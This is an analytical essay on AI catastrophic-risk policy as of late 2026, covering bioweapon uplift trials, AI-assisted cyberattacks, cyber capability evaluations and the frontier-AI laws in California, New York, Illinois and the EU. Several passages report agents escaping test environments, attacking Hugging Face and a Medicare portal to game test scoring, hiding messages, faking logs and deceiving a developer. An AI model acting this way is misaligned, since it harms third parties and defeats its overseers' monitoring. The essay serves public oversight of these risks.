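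That is still true in December 2026, although the reasons for concern are stronger. In Anthropic's published trials, biologists using the newest model tested made about half as many critical errors as those who used Opus 4, and the models have stopped making some of the mistakes that misled novices in 2025. Anthropic now treats its models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, whereas in May 2025 it said only that it could not rule this out. But this judgment comes from the company that sells the models, and it is partly a precaution.

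Skeptics can reply that AI has helped less whenever researchers have tested it on something closer to real laboratory work. AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, roughly doubled the scores of biologists writing a procedure, and made success at a typical laboratory task perhaps 1.4 times as likely. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different people doing different tasks, but they still give good reason to doubt that a higher test score translates directly into the ability to carry out an attack. No published trial covers producing a pathogen in quantity or releasing it, and an attacker could also fail at either step.

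But the laboratory figure comes from models that are more than a year old and people with very little laboratory experience. The most informative trial would test trained biologists in a laboratory with current models, and nobody appears to have published one. METR's researcher expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to measure success in work on new designs. A trial could avoid the second problem by using the same harmless tasks as Active Site. It could recruit recent biology graduates, who are similar to the people with basic training that Anthropic is worried about.

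Graduates would also make the trial more informative, because more of them would succeed. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. To detect a doubling from the 6.6% that Active Site's novices achieved, a trial would need about 320 people in each group. If 30% of graduates succeeded without AI, which is only a guess, 40 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling to 60%. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post about the Active Site trial, suggested recruiting about 100 experts and assigning them at random, which would be about the right size.

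According to METR's researcher, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed, so adding another model would be cheap. A third group could use the same models with their safeguards switched on. If that group did no better than people with only the internet, the result would be evidence for a law requiring such safeguards, at least for models that stay on a company's servers.

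## Whether AI makes large cyberattacks easier

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct than the evidence on biology, because attackers have used AI models against real targets. Anthropic reported most of the public cases, and it can see how people use its own models but not other companies' models.

### The campaign of September 2025

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, closing accounts and warning victims. The group had targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only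 "a handful of successful intrusions".

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If people doing everything themselves would have spent 80–90% of their time on the AI's share, the AI made each hour of their work five to ten times as productive. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, similarly said that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people.

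These figures leave out the work of building the software that directed Claude, which Klein said took more human effort than any other part of the operation. People also had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work.

Outside experts doubted how much the AI had added. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that existing tools could do what Anthropic described and that the company had published nothing defenders could use to detect the group. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such details privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attack but said that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American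 model when they could build their own, and suggested that they might have wanted Washington to notice.

None of these critics denied that the campaign took place. The public evidence suggests that AI helped a skilled, well-funded group attack more targets at once, but not that it gave the group new abilities. AI mostly saved labor, which may matter more than new knowledge to criminals who already know how to break into networks.

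### From a state group to ordinary criminals

Anthropic warned in November 2025 that less experienced groups could soon do the same. Ten months later, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described cases that support this warning, from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking group, whose behavior matched that of Russian state spies, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

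Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude too. They got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and they took data from about 200 customers of one software company. In another case, they went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes a lone activist who targeted European political parties, and a group including Chinese undergraduates whose automated system found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

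Anthropic concluded that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. It had also studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users differed from the rest in how well they coordinated the AI's work, and no longer in their technical skill.

These cases are strong evidence that attackers find AI useful, but unlike the laboratory trials in biology, they do not measure how much it helps. Anthropic chose them because they were unusual, and nobody knows how the same people would have done without AI. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale. None of the attacks used Anthropic's most capable models, so they also provide little evidence about what criminals could do with those.

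### Claude Mythos Preview and early access for defenders

Anthropic announced the first of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to release it publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in a video program that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

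Anthropic gave defenders access to the model first. They included eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The company promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join, including many in power, water and healthcare. In October the company replaced this arrangement with a vetting program that has three levels of access.

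Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview, which is a point in favor of voluntary safety policies. But the restriction covered only one company's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest set of hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

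### What independent tests found

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The security company Irregular later worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved two and a half times as many of these challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group.

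| Tester and task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: average steps completed in the 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 | Mythos Preview: 22 |
| Irregular: challenges solved on real systems, out of 226 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 | GPT-6 Astra: 86 |
| Irregular: average success in long attack scenarios | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 59% |
| Irregular: average success in evasion tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 51% | GPT-6 Astra: 52% |

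The last row matters for well-defended organizations because they have a chance to respond to a model that has become better at breaking in but not at avoiding detection. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected target.

Even a modest success rate is dangerous against a poorly protected target. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^5). According to AISI, one full attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at advertised prices, but repeated attempts are practical only if nobody notices the failures.

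AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above that trend. A separate study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

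Such rates make slow legislation risky. SB 1047 planned for 23 months between its introduction and the first penalties. In that time, the length of tasks models can complete would grow about sevenfold if it doubles every eight months (2^(23/8)) and about thirtyfold if it doubles every 4.7 months (2^(23/4.7)). At the faster rate, if models were limited to 16-minute tasks at the bill's introduction, their successors would handle eight-hour tasks by the time penalties began. The trend may not last, and AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so its estimates for the best models are very uncertain.

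Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at turning flaws into working attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and well ahead of GPT-5.5. Skeptics had thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's capabilities. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models level because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests that were nearly too easy.

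The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Twenty-one large organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May, but they had also started spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Attackers with older models could probably find many of the same flaws, and would benefit most from a new model's help in exploiting them.

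### Weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 AI models also began to find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new quantum attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the American lattice-based standards but expects the attack to improve.

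Anthropic and OpenAI separately told the US government about unpublished weaknesses in cryptography in use today. American officials urged organizations to switch to newer methods faster but saw no immediate, widespread threat. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

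Nobody has reported an attack that uses these weaknesses. They could still matter more than any single software flaw, because the same few cryptographic methods protect banks, governments and private messages, and replacing them takes years. The public also has to trust two companies and a government about how serious the weaknesses are.

### Whether any attack counts as a catastrophe

None of the misuse cases that Anthropic has disclosed appears to meet SB 1047's threshold of mass casualties or $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The case most like such an attack involved an energy company, where the criminals claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported the claim but no resulting damage. The other cases were mostly espionage, theft and extortion, which can be very harmful without meeting that threshold.

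A threshold for catastrophe can also miss harm that is large only in total. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime might cost the world $500 billion a year. If AI raised that by 1%, it would add $5 billion a year, but this could be spread across thousands of unrelated attacks, none of them reaching $500 million. Ordinary criminal law and better security may suit that problem better than a law about catastrophic risk from frontier models.

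### Whether attackers or defenders have gained more

Defenders have gained a great deal where a large organization maintains the software and can afford to fix it quickly. They had Mythos Preview months before anyone expected attackers to have a similar model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months in hacking, as AISI estimates, the head start would be similar or shorter.

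Finding a flaw protects nobody until the developer fixes it and users install the fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and by June the company said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. A hospital running old software may wait years for a fix or be unable to install it.

Anthropic's cases show that attackers have already used weaker models to work faster. Well-funded technology companies are probably safer now than they would have been without AI, while organizations that are slow to update their systems are probably less safe. No public data on successful attacks is good enough to show which effect is larger. Anthropic's early-access program helps the well-funded companies most, although the partners it added in June bring it closer to reaching the slower organizations.

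### Attacks without an attacker

The most widely discussed cyber incidents of 2026 were not cases of misuse. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when some of them broke into Hugging Face. A METR investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. In June, another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September.

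AISI soon saw something similar on a smaller scale when it ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated networks between July 25 and 28. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unauthorized actions in ten of those tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 even tried to deceive a real programmer. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the attempts failed, and AISI warned that the design of its tests had encouraged the behavior.

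Most measures against misuse would not have helped here. No customer had asked for an attack, so checking customers' identities or closing their accounts could not have prevented one. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover internal tests either. SB 1047 came closer to addressing this case, since it listed harm from poorly supervised models as a separate category and required that, before developers began training a model, they be able to shut it down.

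The incidents are still relevant to misuse, because an agent that can break into a real company to improve its test score could probably do the same for a criminal who got around its safeguards. Legislators can therefore use the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence about attacks on real companies, which AISI's tests on undefended networks could not provide.

### What moved legislators

Congress responded to the Chinese campaign with questions. On November 26, 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Amodei to testify about AI, quantum computing and cloud services. The committee wrote that state hackers could misuse American AI even when the developer had strong safeguards and reacted quickly. According to Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Logan Graham of Anthropic was one of the four witnesses who testified on December 17. Hassan and Ernst (2025),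 a Democratic and a Republican senator, sent the National Cyber Director a letter with six questions, including when Anthropic had told the government and how Congress could help. Neither letter proposed rules for AI developers.

Mythos Preview made concern more urgent, though much of it was about defense. In a published letter, Senate Democrats asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan against AI-enabled hacking by July 1, 2026, and complained that CISA had no confirmed director. Amodei cited the model when he called for mandatory testing, and the executive branch began using its existing powers, including a temporary export control order that suspended access to Mythos 5. In August, senators warned that such interventions could be harmful if the government's standards were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", according to CyberScoop. This is a reason to write the power into a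 statute, even for people who accept that the danger is real.

After the agent incidents, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a floor vote on their bill. In a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what such systems could do to computer networks. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, promoted a bill requiring a human-operated off switch. On September 16, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' warnings made binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits necessary. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack.

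The incidents were only part of the cause. Solender notes that several of the new efforts began within a week of public warnings by current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill in September 2025, long before the agents' break-ins. Speaker Johnson signaled that the House would not act before its election recess, and Trump dismissed the alarm. The incidents added pressure to act on existing proposals but did not get any of them passed into federal law.

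### Whether the deadline was right about cyber risk

Supporters of early rules were roughly right about the timing of the cyberattack threat. The first large AI-run campaign came to light just before the end of 2025, and Mythos Preview arrived just over three months after the year ended. Anthropic announced the model in the same month that its original eighteen-month limit, set in October 2024, ran out. The match is partly luck, because Amodei's best-known forecast was about biology. Anthropic both made the forecast and built the model, but AISI and Epoch AI independently confirmed the jump in ability.

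It is much less clear that a law passed by the deadline would have prevented the attacks that followed. The Chinese group used an Anthropic model that already had safeguards, and Anthropic was watching for misuse and disclosed what it found, so a disclosure law would have changed little in that case. It might have done more with developers that watched less closely, but Anthropic's cases cannot show how often attackers used those developers' models. Opponents of early rules can also point out that, a year after the deadline, no known AI-assisted cyberattack has reached the scale that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

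The demand for strict federal rules grew most after the agent incidents. In the case for the deadline, loss of control over AI had come second to misuse. Campaigners such as ControlAI had put it first, and so anticipated the politics of 2026 better than Anthropic did. But they had warned of human extinction, and the agents' known attacks caused far less harm. The incidents are better evidence that companies can lose control of their agents than that the result will be as bad as the campaigners feared.

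## What the law required when 2025 ended

SB 1047's audits and penalties would have started on January 1, 2026. California's milder replacement, SB 53, took effect that day instead. So when 2025 ended, the EU's AI Act was the only law in force in the United States or Europe with rules written for the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking those rules. New York's governor had signed a law for such models that would not apply for another year, and Congress had passed none.

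### Who and what SB 53 covers

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), his office called it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in the policy database AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

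The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
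- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers biological misuse well, because its first branch applies however closely a person directs the model, but it covers cyberattacks poorly. In the Chinese campaign of September 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A court might well call that meaningful oversight, and a similar attack would then fall outside the definition even if it caused $2 billion of damage. SB 1047 had covered attacks in which a model only gave a person precise instructions.

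The legislature also excluded risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form", an exemption much like the one in SB 1047.

Legislators partly accepted Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too. They wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

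### What developers have to publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages risks from using its models internally.

The law sets no standard for any of this. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, developers only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company that used no outside testers could apparently comply by saying so. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 some legal force. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law imposes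 no duty of care, although the legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

Every frontier developer must also publish a short report by the time it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

These rules would have helped with the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the model was large enough to be covered. SB 53 treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to others, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. Google would have had trouble arguing that a "preview" open to the public fell under that exception, so it would probably have had to publish its report on the first day instead of three weeks later.

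Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours in every case. Four kinds of event count:

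- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

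Under the first item, if thieves took the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell the state until somebody got hurt. A warning would be most useful before then. Legislators introduced this weakness late, when they limited several categories to incidents that cause harm.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized these changes. "Illusion" is too strong, because an older section of the Labor Code still protects any employee who reports a violation of the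 law. SB 53 also puts a heavy burden of proof on the company once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal. But the act does little for a programmer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. Some accounts give a higher figure, perhaps because the limit was $10 million until the late amendments. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, so the act imposes duties on smaller ones but no fines. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a missing report could be one violation or one for each day it is missing.

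### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that it would pass in 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted that she appeared to have signed the original version from June.

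That version was much stricter than SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the New York version required companies to have reasonable safeguards and not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York had signed a strict rule before the end of 2025, though its leaders had already agreed to replace it.

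The replacement follows California's text closely and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The State Senate passed it 58–1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and Hochul signed it on March 27. It still differs from California's law in some ways, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. These powers could matter more than the wording of the statute, since the regulator can add detail without another vote. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

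Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditors check whether a company follows its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). A company that promised very little would pass if it kept those promises. The audits do not begin until January 2028.

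### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must run tests on it, including adversarial ones, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, but new ones had to comply at once.

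The Act states these duties in a few lines, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists four dangers: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release, and bring in outside evaluators unless an exception applies. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

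The chapter's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. A company has to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, to the AI Office within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is optional, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it meets them.

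The Commission could not enforce any of this until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

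| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status on December 31, 2025 | Signed, in force the next day | Stricter version signed, changes agreed | Not yet passed | Duties in force, no fines yet |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028, some in 2027 | August 2025 for new models |
| Safety standard for models | None | None | None | General duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
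| Independent checks | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit against the company's own framework | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Power to stop a release | No | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Whether governments met the deadline

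Governments met the end-of-2025 deadline if it only required some binding rules. Europe had rules in force, and California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, a day later. Amodei had said he would worry if governments had done nothing by the end of 2025, and by that standard he had little reason to worry. In an October 2024 post, Anthropic had asked for published frameworks and test results, which SB 53 requires.

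The governments fell well short on another of the post's requests, some way to check what companies published. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the first official report on incidents, with combined and anonymized details, is not due until January 1, 2027. The law does ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes lying riskier for a company, but the state depends mostly on a fairly small group of protected employees to discover the lies. The EU's Code gives the AI Office much more to read, though in 2025 the office had no power to punish a company that sent it nothing.

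No government covered here could have used these laws to stop a dangerous release on December 31, 2025. California still cannot do so under SB 53. The European Commission now can, but it has no general duty to approve models in advance, so it would have to notice the danger and act quickly, especially with an open-weight model. Under the definition used here, Europe had enacted a strict rule before the deadline but could not enforce it until seven months after.

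Disclosure rules can take effect quickly, but anything that needs auditors or a new regulator takes much longer, as supporters of early action had feared. Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and it was in force just under twelve months later, about half the time SB 1047 would have needed before its first penalties. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and its duties begin some eighteen months later. Illinois's audits start eighteen months after the governor signed them into law.

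### SB 53's first serious test

At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the July break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. Many people had assumed that the law covered this sort of event, but the office said it was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

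The text of SB 53 could also support a different answer. METR had found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. It is harder to say whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the state could reasonably have argued that it did, because hundreds of agents had escaped their test environment and attacked a real company.

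Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill counted a model acting on its own as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its yearly audits would have begun only in January 2026, and an auditor might not have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment by the summer. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still wanted a federal regulator instead.

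The public learned about the attack from OpenAI, Hugging Face and investigators whom OpenAI had let in. OpenAI set the terms of that investigation and limited it to a period of 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity weeks earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Seven months after the law took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", though she was not accusing any company of a particular breach.

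Developers kept publishing system cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, contains far more about biological risk than SB 53 requires. But the leading companies were already writing such documents before the law, so the cards are weak evidence of the law's effect.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure it hears about enough of the serious incidents. That is the most urgent fix on the evidence of 2026, because the law produced no required report on the year's best-known AI incident.

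### Enforcement through older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on September 30, and sued on November 16. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026), his office said that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

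The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had already escaped, misled the public about its precautions, and broke its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

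The complaint weakens the case for relying on disclosure. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about no more than a third of them. Some of the rest may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot judge. Bonta complains that even his subpoenas produced little beyond public statements and redacted messages.

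In the suit, Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53, though a court could find a large number of violations. More importantly, he seeks orders that would force OpenAI to change how it tests models. If he wins them, a state will have imposed safety requirements on a frontier developer without an AI statute that sets them. That would be a slow and unpredictable way to regulate, because the process begins only after an attack and the company learns the standard from a judge. Nuisance law may also be less clear to companies than SB 1047, which some of them opposed as too vague.

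### Whether the rules hurt companies

The harm opponents predicted has not appeared so far. Developers covered by SB 53 released increasingly capable models throughout 2026, and none appears to have left California or withheld a model because of the law. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, publicly called for strengthening SB 53.

This is weak evidence about stricter rules. SB 53 requires little that the largest companies were not already doing, and it exempts most of the small companies that opponents worried about. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect. Europe's fines became possible only in August.

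Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws form a patchwork. Levi and colleagues think they do, and that Illinois has added to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. Its description fits the texts better, since New York and Illinois both borrowed heavily from California and a company could write one framework for all three. The differences will grow if New York's regulator uses its powers or if California moves ahead of the others.

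Dean Ball's prediction that a regulator with a narrow purpose would stretch its powers has also not come true yet. The Office of Emergency Services read its authority narrowly even when a serious incident gave it an obvious reason to do otherwise. Elected officials pushed for wider powers instead. In November 2026 Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, recommended state safety standards, compulsory independent testing and the authority to order an emergency shutdown. He also wanted the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. The legislature would still have to turn most of these recommendations into law.

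## Mandatory testing, licensing and liability

Under a transparency law, the developer alone decides whether to release a model. Stricter proposals would give part of that decision to an outside tester, a regulator or a court. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Congress has passed none of them, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

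Anthropic (2026) published its own proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, in June, and in October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to legislators. Amodei went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for evaluators inside AI companies, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

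### Who tests the models

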